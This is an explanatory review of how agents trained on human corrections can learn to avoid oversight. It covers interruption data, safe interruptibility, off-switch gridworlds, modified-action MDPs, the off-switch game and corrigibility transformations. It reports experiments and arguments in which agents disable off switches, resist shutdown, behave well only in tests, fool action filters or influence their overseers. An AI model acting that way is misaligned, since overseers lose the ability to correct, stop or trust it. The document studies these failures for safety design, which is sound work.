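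Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Newcomers check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that newcomers may approve each action only because that was the default. The most experienced users may also have trusted the agent more from the start, since they used it so heavily. The comparison covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day.

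The following invented numbers give four ways for interruptions to rise from 5 to 9 per 100 turns.

| Situation | Errors | Share of errors the user catches | Interruptions for other reasons | Total interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 50% | 1 | 5 |
| The user watches more closely | 8 | 100% | 1 | 9 |
| The tasks get harder | 16 | 50% | 1 | 9 |
| The user changes plans more often | 8 | 50% | 5 | 9 |
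| The agent improves, but the user watches closely and changes plans more often | 6 | 100% | 3 | 9 |

The agent doesn't get worse at its job in any of these four cases, and in one it gets better. A policy trained with a penalty for every interruption would still treat them all as a decline in performance.

Users often interrupt agents for other reasons. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 19% were for reasons that don't imply a mistake by the agent: users had enough help to continue alone, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements.

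A fall in interventions is just as ambiguous. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so it probably did improve, though Claude also judged which tasks succeeded. The approval rate for permission prompts has no such check. It was 93% in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and 97% by August. The rejection rate therefore fell by more than half, which could mean that the agent proposed fewer bad commands or that people read fewer commands before approving them.

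Later that August, an automated check replaced most prompts by default on several plans, so approvals and rejections from before and after the change aren't comparable. A log used for training should therefore record which approval mode was on.

Designers can track changes in trust by giving recent corrections more weight. If the weight halves every 90 days, a correction from a year ago counts about 6% as much as a new one. But a rare, serious error would lose weight just as quickly. Recent approvals may also come from habit, in which case the agent would learn the overseer's complacency sooner.

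### Whose standard the agent learns

Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules, and label the same 125 actions. The cautious reviewer judged 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one judged 87 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This score mostly reflects how differently Turan described the reviewers, but people disagree too, as Pochampally's annotators did on about half of their scenarios.

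A company can distinguish disagreement from random mistakes by showing each overseer the same cases twice, much as Zhang and colleagues did with their videos. If overseers contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, their standards may not conflict.

When overseers' standards differ, training on everyone's corrections makes the agent's behavior depend on how many cases each overseer has, even if nobody chose that rule. Suppose five managers share an agent that handles refunds. One would correct every refund made without her approval, and the other four would never object. The penalty is 10 for a correction and 1 for a question. If each manager is responsible for the same number of refunds, acting without asking brings an average penalty of 2, so the agent asks about every refund, and four out of five questions are needless. If the strict manager is responsible for only 5%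 of the refunds, the average penalty falls to 0.5, and the agent never asks any of the managers, including her.

Adding the overseer's identity to the state fixes this example, because the agent can learn to ask only the strict manager. In practice, a separate policy for each person may have too little data. If a company has 200 examples of an unusual task spread evenly over 50 employees, each has four. If an employee would correct 20% of these actions, there is a 41% chance that their four examples include no corrections. In that case, a policy trained only on those four would have no data showing that it should ask.

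A compromise is to start with the company-wide rate and adjust it for each person. Suppose the 20% rate counts as much as 20 personal examples. After four examples without a correction, the estimate for that employee is 4 / 24, or about 17%, so the agent still asks. The estimate falls below the 10% threshold only after more than 20 such examples. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Hedwig, a personalised system that learns guidelines from a developer's decisions and feedback and adapts them as the developer's preferences change.

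A user may approve 20 actions in a row only because they are busy. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, and found that how closely practitioners check an agent depends partly on time pressure and trust. The researchers advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. They also recommend letting users say whether a rejection applies to one action or to the whole approach, a distinction that a penalty of −1 can't capture.

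Asking people to write down their standard in advance may not work better. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The participants' own written policies blocked fewer actions that went too far than case-by-case approval or review by a model did. Yet people had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

Personal policies suit matters of taste, such as which hotels to book, but are less suited to payments, because the person who approves a payment may not bear the loss. If an employee approves every invoice unread, a personal policy would learn to pay invoices without asking, and the company would lose money on any that should not have been paid.

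The agent can also influence the standard it learns from. In the randomised trial behind Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that the researchers had the agent argue for one of two reasonable options, picked at random, on each of four decisions about method. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. When they had already stated a preference, they switched 60% of the time if the agent disagreed and 6% if it agreed.

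Both options were reasonable, so switching wasn't necessarily a mistake. But a program trained on the final choices would learn a standard that came largely from the agent's randomly assigned preferences. The preferences analysts stated before hearing the agent's argument would be better evidence of their own standards.

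## When a system learns to avoid correction rather than mistakes

An agent that can influence what its overseer wants may also be able to influence how often the overseer corrects it. In the earlier example with a 40% catch rate, acting alone leads to a correction on 8% of unusual tasks. If the agent halves its error rate, corrections fall to 4%. They fall just as far if the agent halves the catch rate and keeps making the same errors. The average penalty per task is

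*p* × *k* × *L*,

where *p* is the error rate, *k* is the catch rate and *L* is the penalty for a correction. Training pushes this product down through whichever of *p* and *k* is easier to change. In the earlier examples, overseers caught less because they were tired or busy. Here, the agent's own actions lower the catch rate, for instance by shifting its errors to places where nobody looks.

Rewarding an agent for corrections creates the opposite problem, because the agent gains from making mistakes that the overseer will catch. Q-OIL gave its robot such a bonus, but had to exclude the bonus from the value estimates for the actions that led to the takeover.

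A correction can matter to an agent even if it carries no reward or penalty, because it changes what the agent earns afterwards. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) considers an agent that earns nothing after a shutdown. The agent does better by preventing the shutdown if it expects to gain reward by continuing, and by causing one if it expects to lose reward. A robot that is 30 steps from a goal worth 20 and loses 1 per step expects a total of −10 if it continues, so it does better to get itself switched off.

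*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it back in. A trip outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors and sort. The person only meant to get it out of the rain and would still prefer it to fetch boxes.

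### The off-switch gridworld

Leike and colleagues built a small test of this problem. A robot on a grid must go through a narrow corridor to reach a goal. On one square of the corridor, there is a 50% chance that an interruption will hold the robot there until the episode ends. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the interruptions, but reaching it makes the route longer.

Let *R* be the reward for reaching the goal and *d* the penalty for the extra steps of the detour. Leaving other steps aside, the direct route is worth *R* / 2 on average and the route past the button is worth *R* − *d*. Disabling the interruptions therefore pays when

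*d* < *R* / 2.

Reaching the goal in the gridworld gives a reward of 50 and each step reduces the reward by 1, so a detour of up to 24 steps would be worthwhile. The incentive to take the detour is stronger in the full environment, because an interrupted robot keeps losing 1 per step until step 100. If the direct route takes 10 steps, it earns 40 without an interruption and −100 with one, for an average of −30. The button route, with a detour of *d* steps, earns 40 − *d*, which is better if the detour is shorter than 70 steps.

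Under the simpler formula, if each interruption brings a reward *B*, disabling interruption yields more reward when *d* is below (*R* − *B*) / 2.

| Reward for an interruption | Disabling pays if the detour costs less than |
|---|---|
| −10 | 30 |
| 0 | 25 |
| 40 | 5 |
| 50 | 0 (never pays) |
| 60 | Never pays, and the robot gains from interruptions |

A penalty for interruptions makes the button more attractive. Only a reward of exactly 50, the amount the robot lost, leaves it indifferent. Orseau and Armstrong credit Armstrong with proposing such compensatory rewards in 2015. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) describes a similar rule, under which the agent updates after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. But someone has to estimate what the agent would have earned, and the agent has a reason to avoid interruptions if the estimate is too low and to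 seek them if it is too high.

Leike and colleagues trained two neural-network learners on the gridworld for a million steps each. A2C learned to press the button that disables its off switch, while Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, did not. The difference in score was only 4 points in their plots, so a developer who watched only the score could easily miss what A2C had done.

Rainbow's result depended on storing the move that was carried out after an interruption, rather than the move the robot had proposed. The researchers had to make a small change to their program to do this.

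### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour rather than as part of its task. During an interruption, the agent follows a separate *interruption policy*, such as stopping or backing away from a cliff. Its overall behaviour is then

*θ* × *I* × *π*(interruption) + (1 − *θ* × *I*) × *π*(own).

Here *π*(own) is the policy the agent is learning, and *I* is 1 if someone has pressed the stop button and 0 if not, though it can also take values in between. The last term, *θ*, is the probability that the agent obeys.

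An agent is *safely interruptible* if its own policy approaches the best policy for a world without interruptions. This must hold for any trigger and any interruption policy, with *θ* rising towards 1 over time. The agent may be interrupted thousands of times, but it learns to act as if it will never be interrupted again.

That differs from maximising the reward the agent will actually receive. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 can earn 1 per step by passing through a state where interruptions happen, or 0.9 per step by staying out of it. Without interruptions, the first route is worth 2 and the second 1.8. An interruption removes the reward for that step, so if the agent obeys at least half of the interruptions, the first route is worth at most 1.75. An agent that takes interruptions into account will therefore avoid that state, and the overseer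 will never get to interrupt it again.

Q-learning has the property because it estimates the value of the next state from the best action available there, even if the overseer makes the agent do something else. In the corridor, suppose that continuing is worth 50 and standing still is worth 0. Q-learning values the corridor square at 50, so the agent has no reason to take the detour. Sarsa, another standard method, uses the value of the next action the agent actually takes. Half the time, that action is standing still, so Sarsa values the square at 25 and the agent takes any detour that reduces its reward by less than 25.

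The fix for Sarsa is to draw the next action in the update from the agent's own policy instead, as if nobody had interrupted. The agent still obeys the interruption, but its estimate for the corridor square goes back to 50.

The guarantee for Q-learning requires the agent to try every action in every state again and again, which it can't do if the overseer stops it every time. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent ignore some interruptions. In one of their schedules, the probability of ignoring one is *c* / √*n* after *n* visits to a state, where *c* is a constant the designer sets between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1, the agent ignores 10% of interruptions after 100 visits and 1% after 10,000. In another, the probability is *c* / log(*t*) after *t* steps, which with *c* = 1 is still about 7% after a million steps. A smaller constant makes the agent ignore fewer interruptions but slows its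 exploration. These schedules cover the worst case, in which the overseer tries to interrupt at every step, so in practice the agent could ignore far fewer. But an overseer who presses a stop button to prevent an irreversible payment would not accept even a 1% chance of being ignored.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove that an ideal agent that learns to act optimally in every deterministic world a computer could simulate can be made safely interruptible. No one could build such an agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently capable reward maximiser must resist shutdown.

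### Interruptions among several agents

Safe interruptibility can fail when several agents learn together, even if each would be safely interruptible alone. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the first and Bob in the second. Both cars are rewarded for speed and penalized for driving too close to the car in front. Adam often takes over to brake, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car learns to follow closely because the time it saves outweighs the small penalty, and Adam becomes afraid to use his controls even though they still work.

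Orseau and Armstrong's definition compares an agent with the best policy for its world. With several agents, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, so El Mhamdi and colleagues instead set a condition on each update. Given the current state, actions and value estimates, the result must not depend on how likely interruptions are. They also require agents to keep exploring.

Q-learners meet this condition if they observe every agent's actions, but not if they observe only their own, because then they can't tell whether a poor result came from their own action or from an interruption of another agent. Suppose two agents earn 1 if they choose the same option and 0 otherwise. The first picks option A. The second currently prefers B but explores at random 20% of the time, so without interruptions the two match 10% of the time. If the second agent is interrupted at every step to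 make it pick B, and obeys 90% of the time, they match only 1% of the time, so the first agent's estimate for A depends on interruptions it can't observe.

El Mhamdi and colleagues restore the property by telling every agent when any of them was interrupted and deleting those steps from the training data. Their proof requires that an interruption depend only on the situation and the action, not on the result. Otherwise deletion can mislead the agents. Deleting every step that led to a certain state, for example, would teach them that they could never reach it. A company that deleted every corrected booking from its log would face a version of the selective-labels problem. The proofs also assume that the agents store their estimates in tables. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to later work and warn that a network may overfit to states that interruptions often send the agents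 to.

### Which learners ignore an override

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis to almost any kind of override, meaning an event that replaces the agent's chosen action. They add a function to the usual description of states, actions and rewards. It gives the probability of each action being carried out, given the state and the agent's policy. They call the result a *modified-action Markov decision process*. Because the function can depend on the whole policy, it can represent an overseer who tests the agent in a simulation and then decides whether to let it act.

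An agent can escape overrides in two ways. It can steer towards states where they are rarer, by hiding or disabling a switch, or change its policy so that it doesn't trigger them, for example by appearing harmless in a test. Langlois and Everitt show that a learner's response to overrides depends on the term it uses for future reward.

| Learner | Term for future reward | Response to overrides |
|---|---|---|
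| Q-learning | Value of the best next action | Ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | Value of an action drawn from the agent's own policy | Ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | Value of the next action carried out | Steers away from states where they happen |
| Evolution strategies | None; compares the total rewards of whole policies | Avoids them in both ways |

Empirical Sarsa is the ordinary version of Sarsa, and virtual Sarsa is the modified one. Empirical Sarsa takes future overrides into account but chooses its current action as if no override could happen now. It can therefore learn to stay away from the overseer, but it can't learn to change what triggers an override. In some environments, it has no stable policy.

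Leike and colleagues had attributed the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to Q-learning being off-policy, like RLIF's algorithm. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it isn't off-policy but still ignores overrides.

Langlois and Everitt tested the four learners in an environment with a flawed reward. The agent chooses whether to do a task in reality or in a simulation, but ends up in the other one 10% of the time. Completing the task earns 2 in reality and 0 in the simulation. Exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in either place. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor tests its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, at a penalty of 3. The last column gives the average reward calculated from these rules.

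| Learner | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Completes the task | Completes the task | 1.8 |

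Each learner reached the same policy in all 100 of its runs. Evolution strategies earned the most by behaving well in the test and then exploiting the flawed reward in reality, although they needed far more training than the others. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low scores, because they keep getting caught, which reveals the flaw.

In a version of the off-switch gridworld, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. Virtual Sarsa became more likely to disable it near the end of training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to unstable training. Another test included a bottle of whisky, which earns the robot a small reward but makes most of its later moves random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, because a learner that ignores overrides also ignores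 damage to its own ability to act. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided it.

A designer can get the right behaviour in both tests by choosing which action to record. If the record contains the move the agent proposed after drinking, Q-learning treats the randomness as part of the world and learns to avoid the whisky. Q-learning ignores the override when the record contains the move carried out, as Rainbow's did. This method works only when the override depends on the agent's action in the current state, so it doesn't work for a supervisor who tests the whole policy.

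These results don't transfer directly to language models, whose reinforcement learning usually relies on *policy gradient* methods. A2C, which disabled the off switch, is one of these methods. Langlois and Everitt tried REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, on a small problem where the override favours the actions that the policy makes least likely. REINFORCE averaged −0.54, slightly worse than the learners that ignore overrides (−0.46), while evolution strategies earned 0.55. REINFORCE neither ignored the override nor exploited it well, and Langlois and Everitt leave fully explaining its behaviour to later work.

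### Why an indifferent agent would not ask

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has already specified the right reward for the task, so the agent has nothing to learn from an interruption. The warehouse robot should ignore the rain stops because its reward already reflects how much people value the boxes outside. With an intervention reward, however, corrections are the only evidence of what people want, and an agent that ignored them would learn nothing.

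Q-learning doesn't remove the incentive to avoid correction in that case, because the correction is now part of the reward. In the off-switch gridworld, suppose each interruption carries a penalty of 10. Q-learning still values the rest of the route at 50, but entering the corridor has an expected penalty of 5, so the agent will disable the switch if the detour reduces its reward by less than 5. With ordinary Sarsa, it will do so if the reduction is less than 30. Q-learning's indifference makes the incentive much weaker, but the penalty used to train the agent to avoid the corridor also gives it a reason to disable the switch. The same applies to RLIF, whose whole reward comes from interventions.

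Removing the penalty makes the agent indifferent to correction again, but leaves it with no reason to ask for help. In the example of 1,000 tasks, such an agent would value acting alone at 0, whether or not the overseer corrected it, and asking at −1, so it would never ask. A deference policy should ask for the overseer's decision whenever *p* × *L* exceeds *c*. This conflicts with safe interruptibility, which requires an agent neither to seek nor to avoid interruptions, because asking is a way of seeking correction.

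A separate measure of harm, such as an audit, would give an indifferent agent something else to learn from. But if the overseer always blocks a harmful action and the record contains only actions that were carried out, the agent gets no data on that action. The exploration condition requires the agent to carry it out sometimes, which is what the overseer is there to prevent. Saunders and colleagues avoided this by penalising the agent for proposing the harmful action, even though their human overseer had blocked it. This penalty teaches the agent without causing harm, but it also gives the agent a reason to get past the block. Langlois and Everitt cite a case from the same research in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter on its actions.

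### Partial solutions

One compromise is to treat corrections differently depending on the reason for them. An overseer may stop a robot because it is about to break something, because it is raining or because its battery needs replacing, and only the first stop is evidence of a mistake. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends recording, for every step, who was in control, why control changed and which later results may count towards earlier decisions. A designer could then penalise only the stops that followed a mistake and make the agent indifferent to the rest. The warehouse robot would no longer have a reason to stay indoors, but it would still have a reason to avoid the stops that carry a penalty.

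The same review describes TORL-VLA, a robot training method that gives the robot's earlier actions no credit for success if a person takes over and rescues a failing attempt. This keeps the robot from learning to rely on rescue, which matters if the overseer will be absent after training. The effect of any such method also depends on the value it substitutes for the rewards after a takeover. If that value is 0, a robot that expected to earn 10 has a reason to avoid takeovers. If it is the reward the robot expected to earn alone, that reason disappears, but so does the sign that something was wrong.

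A designer can also make the penalty depend less on whether the overseer is watching. In another of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, a robot can take a shortcut over a forbidden square. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes and imposes a penalty of 30 for taking it, and the robot can tell whether the supervisor is there. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the long way under supervision and the shortcut otherwise. Interruptions don't affect what Rainbow learns, but that didn't help here because the penalty depended on the supervisor's presence. Some evidence also suggests that language models trained against an overseer's penalties may learn to hide a fault instead of correcting it.

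Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections that make the agent behave as if the supervisor were always there. If the robot couldn't tell when the supervisor was present, the shortcut would carry an expected penalty of 15, so the robot would gain from it only if it saved more than 15 steps. With inspections in 10% of episodes, the expected penalty would be 3, so rarer inspections need larger penalties. The random audits described earlier could work the same way if the agent can't predict them or change what the auditor sees.

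Whether a system learns to avoid correction also depends on its opportunities during training. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. By this definition, a frozen policy, which no longer changes after training, is usually not an agent, but the training process that produced it is. A frozen policy won't learn new ways to avoid its overseer, but it will keep using any it learned in training. If a company retrains its agent every month on the latest corrections, the retraining process can adapt to the overseers even though each version is frozen.

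This definition also suggests a way to test for evasion. A developer could retrain the off-switch robot in a copy of the gridworld where the button does nothing. If the new policy takes the direct route, the original policy took the detour because of how the button affected interruptions. For a deference policy, the developer could retrain the agent in a simulation where nothing it does can change the catch rate, then compare which actions the two versions take without asking. This comparison would be harder to interpret than the gridworld one because the simulation needs a realistic model of how overseers respond to the agent.

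## Objectives that treat correction as information

Penalizing an agent for being corrected gives it a reason to evade its overseer, while an agent that is indifferent to corrections has no reason to ask for them. Another approach is to give the agent the goal of satisfying its overseer's wishes without telling it exactly what they are. Corrections then give the agent evidence about its goal, and it can get more by asking.

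### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* analyzes when such an agent would let a human overseer switch it off. The agent can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the overseer to allow it or switch the agent off. The agent's objective is the best result for the overseer, but only the overseer knows how good the action is.

Suppose the action is worth 10 to the overseer with a probability of 60% and −20 otherwise, and shutdown is worth 0.

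- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for an overseer who always decides correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting is best because the overseer stops exactly the actions that would do harm. The paper proves that waiting for a perfectly rational overseer is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. This advantage depends on the link between the overseer's decision and the action's value. If the off switch worked at random and let half of all actions through, waiting would be worth −1 and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

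Overseers also make mistakes. If the overseer decides wrongly with probability *e*, in good and bad cases alike, waiting is worth 6 − 14*e*, which is still better than shutdown if *e* is below about 43%. The paper itself uses a model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake:

*P*(overseer lets the action go ahead) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U* / *β*)).

Here *U* is the value of the action, and *β* measures how erratic the overseer is. With *β* = 5, the overseer stops a good action 12% of the time but lets a bad one through only 2% of the time, and waiting is worth 5.1. At the other extreme, the paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

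### How learning weakens the case for waiting

Now suppose the robot has watched its overseer for a while and puts the chance of the bad case at 1%. Acting is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7. Waiting is worth 9.9 with a perfect overseer and 9.9 − 10.1*e* with one who errs with probability *e*, so waiting is better only if *e* is below about 2%.

| Chance of the bad case | Acting now | Waiting for a perfect overseer | Waiting is best if the overseer errs less than |
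|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −2 | 6 | 43% of the time |
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | Never strictly best |

Waiting for the overseer with *β* = 5 was well worth it at the start, but at 1% it was worth 8.7, a full point less than acting.

The 2% limit also determines whether the robot would obey an order to stop. Suppose an overseer who errs 5% of the time gives that order. If the robot initially put the chance of the bad case at 1%, the order raises it to 16%, and acting is still worth 5.2. A robot able to ignore the order would therefore ignore it. If the robot initially put the chance at 40%, the order would raise it to 93%, and the robot would stop.

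If the 1% estimate is right, 84% of such orders would be mistakes, so ignoring the order serves the overseer well. But people want an off switch mainly for cases where the robot's estimate is wrong.

*The Off-Switch Game* shows that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. If a designer deliberately makes it more uncertain, the paper shows that the resulting loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. In the example, a robot that always waited for the overseer with the 5% error rate would earn about 9.4 instead of 9.7.

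### Fully updated deference

The objection known as *fully updated deference* starts from this loss of uncertainty. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a dispute between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper. According to the objection, an AI has a better option than letting people switch it off. It can stay on, learn everything it can about what they want, and then act on that. Once people can teach it nothing more, it has no reason to defer to them.

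"The Off-Switch Game" concedes part of this. In its game, the overseer's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from them and then decide. In the example with a 40% risk, a robot that learned the truth this way would earn 6 however unreliable its overseer was.

That would be harmless if the AI learned the right goal. The post describes an AI that considers only three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. Asking questions can help it choose among the three, but no answer can lead it to a goal that isn't on its list. When people try to shut it down, it resists, because staying on lets it find out which of the three is right.

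Russell replies that an AI could become certain of a wrong goal only if its designers had given the true one a probability of zero from the start. If its goal were slightly off and people got 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than without its help. As long as the AI has more to learn, it has reason to ask permission and act cautiously. Staying on to keep observing is also an action, so the AI would propose it before doing it, unless it already knew how people would answer.

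Yudkowsky answers that the AI stops learning when further evidence is no longer worth the effort, and it may still be badly wrong then. It can also predict that it will stop and protect itself in advance. He doubts that anyone can state a learning rule that ends up close enough to what people want. He also thinks that even a perfect rule would produce an AI that needs no correction rather than one that accepts it.

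According to the post, the main question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that people can't correct. An AI with ordinary goals could form such a model. Suppose it assumes that its user errs 5% of the time, but the user approves everything without reading it. Two approvals of the same kind of action would cut the AI's estimate of the chance of harm from 40% to 0.2%, although the approvals carry no information. The AI would then take a later order to stop for a mistake.

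*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues instead that an agent that cares about human preferences will probably care whether it has defied a clear request, whatever else it learns from the request. In the example, acting was worth 5.2 after the order to stop, so the robot would obey if it believed that defiance itself harmed the overseer by more than 5.2. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) allows for such a distinction by having the human send the shutdown command alongside their preferences about actions. The agent still needs some way to determine how much disobedience matters, and it could learn that wrongly too.

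### An agent with a settled goal

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that a benevolent goal doesn't remove an agent's incentive to resist correction. Clark considers an agent that treats its goal as settled, meaning it expects no benefit from being overridden. The possibility of an override can then only reduce how much of the goal the agent expects to achieve, by the chance of an override times the average loss if one happens. This holds for almost any goal that takes time to achieve.

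If the goal is human welfare, the agent can't gain by getting rid of people, but it may still gain by influencing the few who can override it so that they never do. When the goal adds up everyone's welfare, harm to those few barely lowers the total. With 100 overseers for a million people, they make up 0.01% of the total. On Clark's assumptions, the agent gains by influencing them if doing so recovers more than 0.01% of the goal.

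The argument depends heavily on those assumptions. One is that manipulation harms only the people manipulated, and Clark accepts that the argument fails if losing control over the AI harms everyone the AI governs. Clark claims only that the incentive exists, not that current systems act on it.

Clark's exception is more relevant to a deference policy. An agent that is certain of its goal can still value oversight because it expects the overseer to catch its mistakes. A travel agent program may know exactly which holiday a family wants and still type the wrong date. Fully updated deference removes only the reasons for asking that come from uncertainty about people's wishes. The rule of asking when *p* × *L* exceeds *c* also covers errors like the wrong date.

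### Repeated tasks and costly questions

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* tests how much the off-switch result depends on its other assumptions. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a human and a robot share a goal that only the human knows.

The original game lasts one round. Suppose instead that it lasts 100, and the overseer responds to the robot's first proposal by ordering it to shut down. The robot learns that the proposed action is bad, but another one might be good. If the other action has a 10% chance of being worth 1 per round, staying on is worth about 9.9 over the remaining 99 rounds, while shutdown is worth 0. The robot therefore stays on, does nothing for the rest of that round, and proposes the other action in the next.

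The post's remedy is to let the overseer answer "wait", which rejects the action without ordering a shutdown. A rational overseer who orders a shutdown anyway must know that no other action is worthwhile, so the robot has no reason to stay on. But this works only if the overseer doesn't make mistakes, and people find long plans harder to judge than single actions. The post suggests asking about small, simple steps instead. A commenter objects that small steps aren't always easy to judge, because nobody could say whether it was safe to send a particular bit over the internet.

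Small steps also mean many questions, and according to the post, a household robot that asked before picking up every mug would be practically useless. At a 1% risk, even a perfect overseer improves the result by only 0.2, so the robot should act alone if asking lowers it by more than that. This is the usual rule for asking, with *p* = 1% and *L* = 20. Whether such a robot is still corrigible depends on the definition, since it may not ask first but will stop when told.

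The post also suggests that these failures may be mild, because the disobedient robots in its examples tend to pause or look for alternatives rather than do what the overseer has forbidden. But a robot holds back like this only while it trusts the refusal. The robot that started at 1% would go ahead with the action it had been told to stop.

According to the same commenter, human error does little damage if the robot knows exactly how people err. The lasting problem comes from the robot having a wrong model of their errors, as with the user who approves everything without reading it.

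### When each side knows something different

The example of the warehouse robot and the failing shelf showed that private information can undermine deference even if the overseer makes no mistakes. Garber and colleagues also found that giving either the overseer or the AI more information can make the AI defer less.

Suppose an agent wants to install a software update and can ask a manager for approval. The agent knows whether there is a recent backup, and the manager knows whether anyone is using the system. The four combinations are equally likely, a refused update is worth 0, and the agent can't attach a message to its question.

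| | System idle | System in use |
|---|---|---|
| Recent backup | 3 | 3 |
| Old backup | 3 | −5 |

If the agent always asks, the manager refuses whenever she sees that the system is in use, because she expects an average result of −1. This also blocks updates that a recent backup would have made safe, and the overall average is 1.5. If the agent instead installs the update without asking when the backup is recent and asks when it is old, she refuses only the harmful updates, and the average rises to 2.25. Under this policy, which is the best one, the agent acts without asking her half the time, even though she is rational and wants the same thing as the agent.

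Now suppose she doesn't know whether the system is in use. If the agent proposes the update only when the backup is recent, and she always approves, they earn 1.5. This is the most they can get with what they know, and the agent never has to act alone. Telling her whether the system is in use improves the result but gives the agent a reason to bypass her. If she could also see the age of the backup, the agent could ask every time and they would still average 2.25, so a question works best when it includes what the agent has found.

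Garber and colleagues warn that the payoffs in such a model may leave out some of what the human cares about. An agent that avoids shutdown to maximise those payoffs could then do harm even if its policy is optimal in the game. They also assume a single round, a rational human and no penalty for asking questions, so repeated play and human error add further problems.

### Making refusal free

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Rubi Hudson starts from any ordinary goal and changes how the agent earns reward for it. The agent doesn't need to care about human wishes. An *update* here is a shutdown or a change of goal that arrives through an approved channel. The construction has four parts.

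1. With every action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or reject updates. Rejecting them is free.
2. A predictor estimates the total reward the action would lead to under the original goal if the agent rejected updates.
3. The agent receives this estimate as its reward, whether it accepts or rejects, plus a small bonus *δ* for accepting.
4. The agent's discount factor is 0, so it cares only about this immediate reward. The estimate already includes the long-term consequences.

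Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to an agent and disabling the off switch subtracts 1. If the agent leaves the switch alone and accepts updates, the overseer will shut it down 90% of the time. Let *δ* be 0.5.

| What the agent does | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone, rejects updates | 10 | 10 |
| Disables the switch, rejects updates | 9 | 9 |
| Disables the switch, accepts updates | 9 | 9.5 |
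| Leaves the switch alone, accepts updates | 1 | 10.5 |

Because the agent can refuse an update without giving anything up, it has no reason to sacrifice anything to disable the switch, and the bonus then makes refusing unattractive too. Hudson proves that the resulting goal gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates, and that the agent does its task as well as before until an update arrives. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't value preventing updates for its own sake, and that the world responds to the agent's actions rather than its goal. The new reward doesn't discourage the agent from blocking updates if it can do so without giving anything up.

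Compensating an agent for the reward it expected to lose in a shutdown gives it a reason to inflate its expectations. Hudson avoids this by giving the compensation after the agent chooses an action but before it carries the action out, so any later change to its beliefs can't affect the compensation.

### Two gridworld tests

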